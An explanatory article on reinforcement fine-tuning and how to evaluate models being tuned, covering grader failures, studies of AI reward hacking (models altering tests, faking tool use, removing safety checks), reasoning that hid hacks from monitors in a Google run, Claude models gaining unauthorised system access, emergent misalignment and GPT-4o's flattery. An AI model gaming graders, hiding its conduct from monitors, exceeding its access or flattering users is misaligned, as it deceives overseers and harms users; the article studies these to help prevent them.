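A checker's accuracy, measured before training, can also go out of date as the model changes. *Checking the Checkers* describes a checker without reference answers that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one, whose mistakes were presumably more plausible.

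### How language-model judges fail in training

Judges can accept answers that have no content. In one experiment in the survey, a judge tended to approve responses that opened like a careful explanation. After training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of a stock opening phrase. In another experiment, five of ten training runs on MATH problems collapsed, mostly because the judge sometimes accepted an empty response and the model learned to return one. This took only about 170 steps.

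Failures with rubrics are harder to spot because the answers still look plausible. In one study, stronger models checked the criteria that a judge newly marked as met while a medical model was being trained. With a weak judge, 39% of these apparent improvements were false early in training and 65% were false later. This supports the suspicion that some of the large HealthBench gains from rubric training come from learning what earns credit. Human approval can mislead in a similar way, as it did with the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

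The reward models that Gao and colleagues tested in 2022 failed in a similar way. DeepSeek's choice to use checking programs instead was sound for final answers in mathematics, since rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong ones. Programs that check a less direct measure of success are easier to exploit. On a logic benchmark, models had to find a general rule, but the checker tested only the labels the rule produced. In up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model trained with RLVR listed the labels instead of finding the rule.

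### Cheating in coding and agent tasks

A coding agent can often change the files that determine its score. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI trained a model from its o3-mini family on programming tasks with a grader that did not detect when the model altered the tests. By the end of training, the model cheated in about 80% of attempts. A copy trained on the same tasks with a stricter grader attempted to cheat almost 0% of the time.

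*Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which eight models trained in a setup that let them overwrite the testing program, and only two learned to do so. The researchers also gave six models SFT on another model's solutions before RL. Only 1.2% of those solutions involved cheating, but two of the six models began to cheat within 100 steps of RL, and their true performance collapsed. Training a model on another model's output can therefore pass on cheating as well as skills.

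Models are most likely to cheat when they can earn little reward honestly. Microsoft's small model Phi-4-mini, trained on programming problems too hard for it, ended up cheating in 99.9% of attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. In experiments of this kind, early attempts to tamper with the grader often failed and became rarer, then resumed later in training and succeeded, which a developer who stopped monitoring after the first decline would have missed.

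Models can also cheat when they are tested after training. In one audit of agents that use tools, 13 leading models exploited weaknesses in the scripts that graded them at rates from 0% to 22.3%. In another audit, an automated attacker looked for wrong fixes that would still pass the tests, and found them for 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified. That means a model could cheat on those tasks, but it doesn't measure how often models do.

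Cheating rates from different tests are hard to compare because they depend on how many loopholes a task has, how hard the task is to do properly, and what the evaluator counts as cheating. A rate of zero may only mean that the model did not notice a loophole.

The problem persisted in the leading models of 2026. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which both report reward hacking. According to the paper, hacking methods have become more varied and sophisticated as models have improved, and have sometimes caused incidents outside the laboratory. However, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that the newest models from the same two companies are far less likely to cheat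 on complex tasks.

### Bad advice in one field, bad behaviour in others

A 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues suggests that a model that exploits a weak grader could also cause harm outside that task. They used SFT to train GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

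OpenAI's researchers tested whether RL could have the same effect. They trained o3-mini and a "helpful-only" version of it, which had no safety training, in four separate fields: programming, health, law and car maintenance. The grader was a language model instructed to reward inaccurate answers or, for programming, insecure code. For comparison, they trained other copies with a grader that rewarded accurate answers.

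They then asked each model 44 unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Wanting more power did not count on its own. Long training made some models incoherent, so the researchers tested the latest checkpoint at which fewer than 5% of the answers were incoherent.

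Rewarding bad answers in a single field caused substantial misalignment in many of the experiments. The effect was much stronger in the helpful-only models, so safety training seems to have given some protection. Safety training gave no protection when the researchers used SFT on bad advice instead. For example, after SFT on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

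The RL result is more surprising than the SFT result because the model receives only a number in RL, while an example answer used in SFT may carry a malicious attitude in its wording that the model can copy. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it that training only has to strengthen.

The models' written reasoning fits this idea. The original o3-mini often referred to itself as ChatGPT when deciding how to answer. Models rewarded for bad advice sometimes mentioned other characters instead, such as a "bad boy persona".

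### A feature that resembles a character

Wang and colleagues looked for such a representation using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features. Each feature tends to be active for a particular kind of text. They measured the activity of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o before and after SFT on bad advice, and picked 1,000 whose activity had increased. They artificially strengthened each one to see which changed the model's behaviour.

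Ten features had a strong effect. The strongest, the "toxic persona" feature, is most active in pretraining text that quotes morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Several of the other nine are associated with sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

A narrow reward can have broad effects, possibly because a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining. If training rewards bad advice about cars, it can make such advice more likely by strengthening a malicious character, which also behaves badly in other situations.

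Two later papers support the account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The team also searched a million web pages for text related to these features and found many stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant pattern of activity in a model before any harmful training. This is stronger evidence that the pattern helps cause the misalignment, because a pattern found only afterwards could be an effect.

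The toxic persona feature may also give early warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples for SFT, visible misalignment appeared once 25% of the health examples or 75% of the coding examples were bad. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad and the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

Repairing the damage took little training. When the researchers took a GPT-4o model misaligned by SFT on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. The same amount of training on good health advice lowered the score to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

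The study has important limits. The researchers deliberately rewarded bad answers, which no ordinary developer would do. They also knew what misbehaviour to look for, and it was easy to provoke and recognise. They compared models before and after a short period of training, and longer training might change a model's internal activity too much for the same features to remain useful.

### From cheating on code to other misconduct

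A developer is far more likely to reward cheating by accident than to reward bad advice on purpose. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the 44 questions to the o3-mini model that had learned to alter its tests, and to a version of GPT-4o that they had trained with SFT on 6,000 examples of cheating. Both models scored 0% for misalignment.

More specific tests did find changes. The cheating o3-mini model was more likely than its honest counterpart to pretend it had used a tool it did not have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal, such as making a program more efficient. Both tendencies increased during RL. In the model trained with the stricter grader, pretending to use tools became less common. The cheating version of GPT-4o got worse in both respects, and also more often made up facts about events after its training data ended.

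In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reported that learning to cheat on coding tasks led models to other misconduct. Hu and colleagues cite it as evidence that reward hacking could lead a model to sabotage research. Anthropic's training was closer to ordinary practice than OpenAI's experiments with bad advice, because it rewarded cheating rather than malice.

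A willingness to do harm for the sake of a task has also appeared outside such experiments. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another in August. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and in Anthropic's three cases a faulty setup had given them internet access. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". It does not say that reward hacking caused these faults, and was still investigating how they arose.

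RL may teach a model to care about whatever produces its reward. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI to develop a way to measure this. They took checkpoints from different points in RLVR and trained each on invented documents about what its grader likes and what some other authority likes, such as the law or the user. They then tracked whose wishes the model followed as RLVR went on. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find that RLVR made the model favour the grader's wishes. This is a single small replication, but it suggests that ordinary RLVR doesn't always make a model seek reward for its own sake.

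To predict which training runs will cause trouble, developers would need to know what makes a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures on a trait, so that developers could address the cause directly.

### The penalty that reached Gemini's written reasoning

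A cheating model often describes what it is doing in its written reasoning, so developers can look for cheating there. This works less well if the reasoning itself affects the reward. Google published an example of this problem when it released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the example to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

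Google had meant to penalise shortcuts, but in one training run the penalty accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, including Argon. The details are in the company's safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures:

| Measure | Change during training |
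|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Cheating had probably increased, although someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the signs of hacking, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks that the reasoning did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

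Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the part of the system that set the reward. In that run, the model wrote about hacking roughly as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, although the evidence comes from only two small runs.

Before the penalty, leaving a shortcut out of the reasoning did not increase the model's reward, so the text was useful evidence of what the model was doing. Once the penalty applied, the model got the same reward for leaving the shortcut out as for not taking it, and leaving it out was easier when the shortcut still increased the reward. A monitor that read the reasoning could have caught at most 89% of the hacks at the start of the run and 64% at the end.

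The same thing can happen to any check that becomes part of the reward. Choosing a checkpoint by its validation score does limited damage, because the developer chooses among only a few. RL samples millions of responses and reinforces whichever get past the check. To keep a monitor reliable, a developer therefore has to leave at least one source of evidence out of the reward.

### How far better graders and monitoring help

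There is good evidence that better graders can prevent much of this cheating. The two copies of o3-mini trained on the same tasks, but because their graders differed, one cheated 80% of the time and the other almost never did. For agents that use tools, *Checking the Checkers* reports that stronger graders reduced the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%. Success at the tasks did not fall, which suggests that the agents had not depended on cheating to succeed.

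An automated process fixed nine of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. In another study, researchers used 16 sample solutions for each programming task to predict where the tests would accept wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the wrongly accepted solutions. The faulty tests had inflated the training score by about eight points, but the model did not learn to exploit them over 800 steps, and its accuracy on other problems hardly changed.

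Developers can also strengthen a language-model judge by training it on examples that fooled it. In one set of experiments, this prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge, but a new search still found responses that fooled the stronger judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

Occasionally using a more expensive, trusted grader also helps. In the arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty grader with an accurate one at every tenth step. This restored most of the progress in runs that had stalled. Runs that had collapsed needed the accurate grader at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

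Monitoring works best against obvious cheating. A language model's average F1 score across categories for detecting artificial coding hacks rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it compared ten attempts side by side instead of judging one at a time. On hacks that can be recognised only from what the code means, it scored between 0 and 0.4.

If a developer penalizes the hacks that a monitor finds, training rewards the model for hacks that the monitor misses, as in Google's run. Hu and colleagues propose a method called GRAFT, which adds a separate set of weights to the model and confines the changes from detected hacks to that set. The developer deletes the added weights after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, this removed both the hacks the monitor had found and those it had missed, and the models still learned the task.

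In another approach, researchers found a pattern in Phi-4-mini's internal activity that became stronger when the model cheated, and they reduced the reward signal for attempts that showed it. The model then cheated in 24.9% of its attempts, down from 99.9%, and solved 12.0% of problems, up from 1.2%. Because the pattern is now part of the training signal, it could become less reliable for detecting cheating in longer runs.

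The evidence for these defences is narrow. Only seven of the 58 studies in the survey tested a defence against exploitable errors during RL, and each used a single task or a few models. None examined training on long agent tasks, where a model has the most opportunities to tamper with its surroundings.

More accurate grading also can't fix a badly chosen goal. In the medical rubric study, a strong judge applied the criteria much more reliably than a weak one and avoided its growing errors. Yet when other judges compared answers without seeing the rubric, they preferred the model's answers from before training on 78% of the prompts.

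## How to test a model that is being tuned

A team that compares finished models can reuse the same tasks, grader and settings for years. When it also trains a model on the scores, several habits need replacing:

| | Testing a fixed model | Testing a model in training |
|---|---|---|
| Time limits and setup | Keep them the same for every model | Correct them before training, because the model will adapt to them |
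| Grader errors | Estimate how common they are | Find the cause and remove it |
| Final test | New tasks, same grader | New tasks, and a grader that played no part in training |
| Other skills | Test them once | Test them at every checkpoint |
| Release | Compare scores | Compare scores, but let testers block the release |

### Check the eval before training

In July 2026 Will Brown and Florian Brand of Prime Intellect gave an online talk for Maven, a teaching platform, about what to do with a poor eval score. hamel.dev's *Turn Eval Results Into a Better Model* summarises their advice, which puts tuning last:

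1. Read the records of the model's attempts to find out what is failing.
2. Fix the eval and the environment.
3. Improve the information the model receives, and the harness that gives it tools and instructions.
4. Tune the model.

Prime Intellect sells RL training, so it had no commercial reason to put tuning last.

Their example was Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Making the time limits five times longer raised the score from 46.3% to 60.97%, or about 13 more tasks, with no change to the model. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert reports gains of 6 to 15 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with limits three to five times longer.

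If a team had tuned the model under the old limits, the grader would have scored slow but successful attempts as failures, and the model would have learned to finish quickly. DAPO describes a similar problem with responses cut off at the length limit.

More generous limits can also change what an eval measures. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources, from exactly what each task specifies to no limit at all. Tripling the specified resources reduced setup failures from 5.8% to 2.1% but hardly changed the success rate, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, setup failures fell by only another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost four because the agent could use methods that needed more memory. In one statistics task, for example,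 some models start by installing a large collection of standard software, which crashes if memory is tight, while others write the mathematics themselves. Success rates at the strictest and loosest settings differed by six points.

For RFT, the best limits are probably those of the system that will run the finished model. A model trained with unlimited memory may learn methods that fail when it has less.

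Brown and Brand also warned against limits on response length that cut off reasoning, and against testing at temperature 0 if the model was trained to sample at 1. Default settings can cause these problems. AWS's *Model evaluation*, a guide to Amazon's service for tuning agents, lists a default temperature of 0, a maximum of 4,096 tokens per turn, and a time limit of ten minutes. An attempt that exceeds the time limit counts as failed unless a retry succeeds. These settings may suit a short customer service task, but half of the software engineering rollouts in Microsoft AI's chart took more than 90 minutes.

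The tasks themselves may be faulty. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of that benchmark, covering tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions, which means at least about 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some were too strict, too vague or misleading. Snorkel AI reports that Terminal-Bench 2.1 corrected 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. These public tests had faults even though many people had used and examined them, so a company's private eval could easily have as many.

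A team that corrects an eval also has to update its old results. Terminal-Bench, now in version 4.0, requires rerunning the models after a change to the tasks, tools or computing resources, and regrading the saved answers after a change to the grader. If only the documentation changes, the old scores still stand. Without such a rule, a team that fixes its grader halfway through a project could mistake the effect of the fix for an effect of tuning.

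Brown and Brand recommend tuning only if a program can verify the answer and the model scores above 0 and below 100. Developers who train with rubrics have had some success without meeting the first condition. The second condition is not enough, because a model can have an overall score in that range even if it always solves some tasks and never solves the rest, and with GRPO it learns nothing from either kind. The team should therefore check the success rate on each task.

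Reading the attempts is also worthwhile after a score rises. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how an Anthropic engineer named Buleandra was about to report a large improvement in a newer model's ability to query databases. The records showed that the newer model tended to limit how many rows each query returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After he fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared.

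### Audit the grader against experts

The next step is to have experts grade a sample of answers without seeing the grader's scores. Testers should then measure agreement separately for the answers the grader accepted and those it rejected, because overall agreement can be misleading. If a model is right 10% of the time, a grader that rejects everything agrees with a perfect expert on 90% of the answers.

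Accepted answers are the most important to check because training reinforces them. In the earlier example, the grader accepted 5% of wrong answers, and 31% of the answers it accepted were wrong. An expert who read 20 accepted answers would find about six wrong ones. But wrongly accepted answers make up only 4.5% of all answers, so 20 answers picked at random from the full set would have a 40% chance of including none.

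The experts also need to check the reference answers. Lambert gives an example from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists. One question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the official answer is oganesson. But oganesson does not occur naturally, and it is probably a solid and probably too reactive to count as noble. A model trained on this question would lose reward for giving a better answer.

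An audit before training covers only the kinds of answers the model already gives, so the team should keep reading the highest-scoring answers during training, since those are the ones the model is learning to produce. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model trained to obey constraints that a program can check. The prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit. The answer also had to contain at least 972 words, use "interview" five times, include four other given words, and highlight six sections. The model's answer would pass the checks for those constraints, but it repeated the five required words in bold over and over and never worked out a price.

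Microsoft (2026) lists two warning signs for customers of its RFT service: the score rises while the answers visibly get worse, or the answers match the grader's pattern without completing the task. For example, an agent might call the right tool with the wrong information and still pass a check that only covers whether the tool was called. Microsoft suggests giving separate credit for the outcome, tool use and safety, and requiring important intermediate steps, such as looking up a record before changing it.

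The audit also has to continue after launch if a language model does the grading. Anthropic describes how Descript, which makes video-editing software, moved from human grading to language-model judges. Descript's product team writes the criteria, and people periodically check the judges' scores.

### Keep a held-out test with a different grader

The final test needs new tasks and a different grader, because a model that has learned to exploit the old grader will still score well on it. For example, if a string check was used to reward correct renewal dates during tuning, a lawyer could compare a sample of the answers with the contracts.

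The gap between the two graders' scores is often more informative than either score alone. Suppose the model's score from the string check rises from 70% to 90% after tuning, while its score from the lawyer rises from 66% to 68%. The gap has grown from four points to 22, so most of the apparent gain probably reflects how the check scores answers, not better answers.

Another way to test a model independently is to hold out whole types of task, as researchers did with IFEval, which has about 540 prompts with 25 types of constraint, such as a maximum number of sentences. Developers began training on the same types of constraint, but Tülu 3's unseen evaluations suggested that the gains did not carry over to other types. Pyatkin and colleagues therefore made IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, such as requiring two statements for every question. The prompts come from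 real chatbot conversations that had been kept out of the public release.

By 2025, models with 2 billion parameters could score over 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute this gap to overfitting. However, they chose IFBench's new constraints partly for their difficulty, so some of the gap comes from IFBench being harder.

Their training experiments are better evidence. They took the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after its DPO stage and trained it further with either DPO or GRPO, on the same prompts and with the same checking programs:

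| Model | IFEval (%) | IFBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| More DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |

GRPO beat DPO by ten points on IFEval but by only 1.3 points on IFBench, which is less than the standard error of about 2.7 points for a test of 300 prompts. A team that used only IFEval would have greatly overestimated GRPO's advantage.

Gains can carry over to constraints the model was not trained on, though. The best GRPO run from the same starting model reached 92.2% on IFEval and 44.6% on IFBench. Its training used all 25 IFEval constraint types and 29 new ones that were not in IFBench, often with several in one prompt. In separate experiments, training on several constraints at once improved both scores, while adding more of IFEval's constraint types affected the IFBench score less than the IFEval score.

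The numbers used in the training constraints also affected performance. In another experiment, the training prompts set a maximum of 20 to 40 sentences and the test prompts a maximum of 1 to 20, with similar changes to other constraints. The model did worse than one trained on the test's range, while training on a wider range that included the test's range worked as well or better. For the contract task, this suggests training on terms of many different lengths and keeping a few unusual ones for the final test.

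Pyatkin and colleagues also graded the responses a second way. They removed the constraints from the prompts and had GPT-4.1 rate how well each response answered what remained. GRPO had made the model better at following constraints, but GPT-4.1 rated its responses lower than those from before the training, on both IFEval and IFBench prompts. The same training lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat judged by a language model, from 33.5 to 21.3.

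As a remedy, they added a reward model to the checking programs. With V as the checkers' reward and S as the reward model's score, the new reward was

- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or less
- V if V is 0 or less

The threshold of 7 was about the average score. A response like the one about the flower shop would now lose half a point if the reward model rated it poorly. This version scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval, close to the original model's score, and 86.1% on IFEval. It scored 30% on IFBench, losing most of the best run's 19-point gain.

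The improvement on AlpacaEval is hard to interpret because the reward model and AlpacaEval's judge are both meant to predict which answers people prefer. A team that adds a second grader to the reward needs a third for the final test.

Researchers still use IFEval alongside tests with other constraints and graders. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports results on IFEval, IFBench and FollowBench. FollowBench uses a language model to judge constraints that a program can't check.

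### Measure the starting model more than once

Before training, the team needs an accurate score for the starting model. Microsoft suggests trying different prompts to get the best performance from the model, then measuring a baseline on 10 to 100 examples. That many examples are enough to find mistakes in the setup, but too few to measure a modest gain. With 50 examples and 70% accuracy, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points.

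Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much scores vary when the weights stay the same. They tested nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, a number that determines which tokens the software samples. Scores on AIME 2024 varied by as much as 15 points. The test has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

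Changing the temperature changed scores by up to 15 points, and running the same test on different computers changed them by up to eight. One model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running small tests at least ten times, using the best temperature for each model, and allowing enough space for long answers.

They then retested models that other researchers had tuned with RL. One group had reported gains of 10 to 15 points for its Open-RS models, which started from a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions. In the new tests, the starting model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, and the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. These differences are well within the noise. DeepScaleR, tuned from the same model, did improve, from 28.7% to 37.0% on AIME 2024 and from 22.3% to 30.3% on AIME 2025.

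Other gains were real on one test but did not carry over to another. An RL method called LIMR raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 20.7% to 30.7% on AIME 2024, but its score on AIME 2025 fell from 8.7% to 7.8%. Hochlehnert and colleagues see this as overfitting. The model had also memorised many older mathematics problems in pretraining, which could have contributed. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that gains from SFT carried over better, but the SFT models had learned from solutions written by much stronger models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

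Averaging ten runs reduces the noise from sampling. If single runs have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, as the starting model's did, the average has a standard error of 1.5 points. Averaging doesn't make up for having only 30 problems, which may happen to suit one model. Results also vary because two training runs with the same settings can produce different models. A team comparing two graders should therefore train with each more than once if possible.

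Scores vary less when tests are larger or repeated. Lambert measured this variation during the development of Olmo 3. The standard deviation over three runs, averaged across 14 models, was 1.48 points on the science test GPQA, 0.88 on IFEval, 0.54 on AIME 2024 with 32 attempts per problem, and 0.25 on MATH. He treats a one-point gap between the scores two companies announce as noise. For agent tests, Anthropic advises scepticism about any gap below three points unless the setups match. *Terminal-Bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* compared neighbouring agents on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard and found that chance could explain the difference in 24 of 25 pairs.

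Unlike readers of a leaderboard, a team tuning a model can compare its results before and after tuning, task by task. Suppose the starting model gets 140 of 200 contracts right and the tuned model gets 154, a gain of seven points. If the team treats the scores as two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is 4.4 points, and the gain could easily be luck. But suppose the tuned model corrected 24 of the starting model's errors and made ten new ones. Only those 34 contracts contribute to the difference, so its standard error is about (√34)/200, or 2.9 points, and the gain is more convincing. The ten contracts with new errors are also the first ones to read.

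AWS's service can run both versions on the same prompts in a single job. Its guide warns against testing on training prompts and recommends using the same test set in every round.

### Test other skills at every checkpoint

Because RFT can harm skills that the reward doesn't measure, a team also needs regression tests. These can include real requests that an earlier version got wrong, as AWS recommends, so that old faults don't return unnoticed. They can also include tasks that every model now passes. Terminal-Bench removes such tasks because they no longer distinguish between models, but a tuned model that fails one has probably lost a skill. Descript keeps separate test sets for quality and regressions.

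Regression tests should run at each checkpoint, not just at the end, because damage may come late in training, as it did in Yue and colleagues' GRPO experiment when pass@256 fell. AWS's service reports both pass@k and the chance that all k attempts succeed, but the team has to raise the temperature above its default of 0 to get varied attempts.

A drop in a benchmark score should be judged against the noise in that score. Pyatkin and colleagues describe their best GRPO run from Tülu 3 as comparable to other models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The GSM8K score fell from 84.3% to 83.2%, about one standard error. The MMLU score fell from 68.7% to 66.4%, about ten times the standard deviation of 0.22 points in Lambert's figures. The loss of general knowledge was therefore probably real, though small.

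Running many regression tests will produce false alarms. If a team runs 20 independent tests and sets each threshold so that luck alone causes a failure 5% of the time, a checkpoint that has not regressed has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Repeating the failed test with new samples usually shows whether the drop is real.

Safety needs its own tests, because even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. A model that complies with one in 100 harmful requests still has about a 5% chance of refusing all 300 in a test, so a perfect score doesn't rule out that rate. A coding agent also needs to be tested on tasks it could pass by cheating, such as by editing the tests or by pretending to have used a missing tool, as o3-mini did after training with a weak grader.

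Cost limits how much a team can test. Lambert cites an estimate from Brand that one thorough run of a modern set of agent tests can cost more than $100,000. A sensible compromise is to run a small set of tests at every checkpoint and the full set only on the version the team expects to release.

### Choose a checkpoint, then test it once

Suppose a run produces ten checkpoints, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and the team scores each on 200 validation tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the top-scoring checkpoint would score about 75%, five points too high.

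In practice, the excess is smaller because the scores are correlated. Checkpoints from one run have similar weights and tend to fail on the same tasks. If the 200 tasks happen to be easy, all ten scores go up together, which doesn't affect which checkpoint wins. Only the differences between checkpoints do. With a correlation of ρ between the errors, the expected excess is

1.54 × 3.2 × √(1 − ρ)

When the chance errors in the candidates' scores have a correlation of 0.75, the average overstatement of the winner's score falls from five points to 2.5. Luck that the candidates share still affects the winner's score, but it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

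OpenAI's service kept the three checkpoints with the highest validation reward. If the ten checkpoints in the example had independent errors, the top three would score about 75%, 73% and 72% on average, although the true score of each is 70%. A customer who then ran all three on a held-out test of 200 tasks and reported the best result would overstate the score again, by about 2.7 points on average. It is better to choose one of the three first, by using the regression tests and reading the answers, and then run the held-out test only on that one.

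Regression tests used to choose between models become validation sets, so the chosen model's scores on them are slightly too high. The held-out test also becomes a validation set if the team changes the grader and retrains after a disappointing result. A project with several rounds of tuning therefore needs a supply of new test tasks.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer followed these rules. Lambert describes evals inside the leading laboratories as "more of a training target than a monitoring lens". He says the laboratories work to improve their scores on 50 or more internal priorities and publish results for a selection of public tests. They don't disclose which of those tests guided training and which they held out.

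### GPT-4o's flattering update

A release can be bad even when the model scores well and its checkpoint was chosen carefully, as OpenAI found in April 2025. Over 24 and 25 April, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI later acknowledged that this could be dangerous for people who were emotionally dependent on the model or had mental health problems.

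OpenAI published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and attributes the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the training and the decision to release.

OpenAI trained its chat models with SFT and then with RL, using a weighted combination of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of feedback, the model's memory of past conversations, and newer data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had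 limited sycophancy. It also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this was common.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual evals, including tests of mathematics, programming, chat and personality, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their responses with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

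The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because both measured much the same thing. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between two answers, and how much people use the model. A model rewarded for thumbs-up ratings should do well on these tests whether its answers are better or just more flattering.

The only warning came from the experienced staff who talk to each new OpenAI model before launch, some of whom said that this one "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related issues such as emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The company had to weigh favourable test results against vague doubts, and it released the model, a decision it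 later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal data had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced the worst effects. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its rules for releases. Behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality flaws, can now block a launch, as safety risks already could. The company committed to act on testers' judgement even when A/B tests look good, and added sycophancy to its release tests. It also planned an early test for users who want to give direct feedback, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

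The rule about testers might have stopped the update if it had been in force in April, but only if somebody had treated "slightly off" as a reason to delay. The new tests are a more dependable way to catch sycophancy, but OpenAI will still depend on its testers and on users' reports after release to find faults that nobody has thought to measure.

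## OpenAI closes self-serve tuning in 2026, and others continue

In May 2026, a year after opening RFT to the public, OpenAI announced it was winding down fine-tuning for outside developers. A month later it announced it would end its Evals product, which shared graders with RFT. Other companies still offer tuning, and the largest laboratories now use more computing for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

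### The closing dates

OpenAI is closing the two products in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never run fine-tuning can no longer start jobs |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer start jobs |
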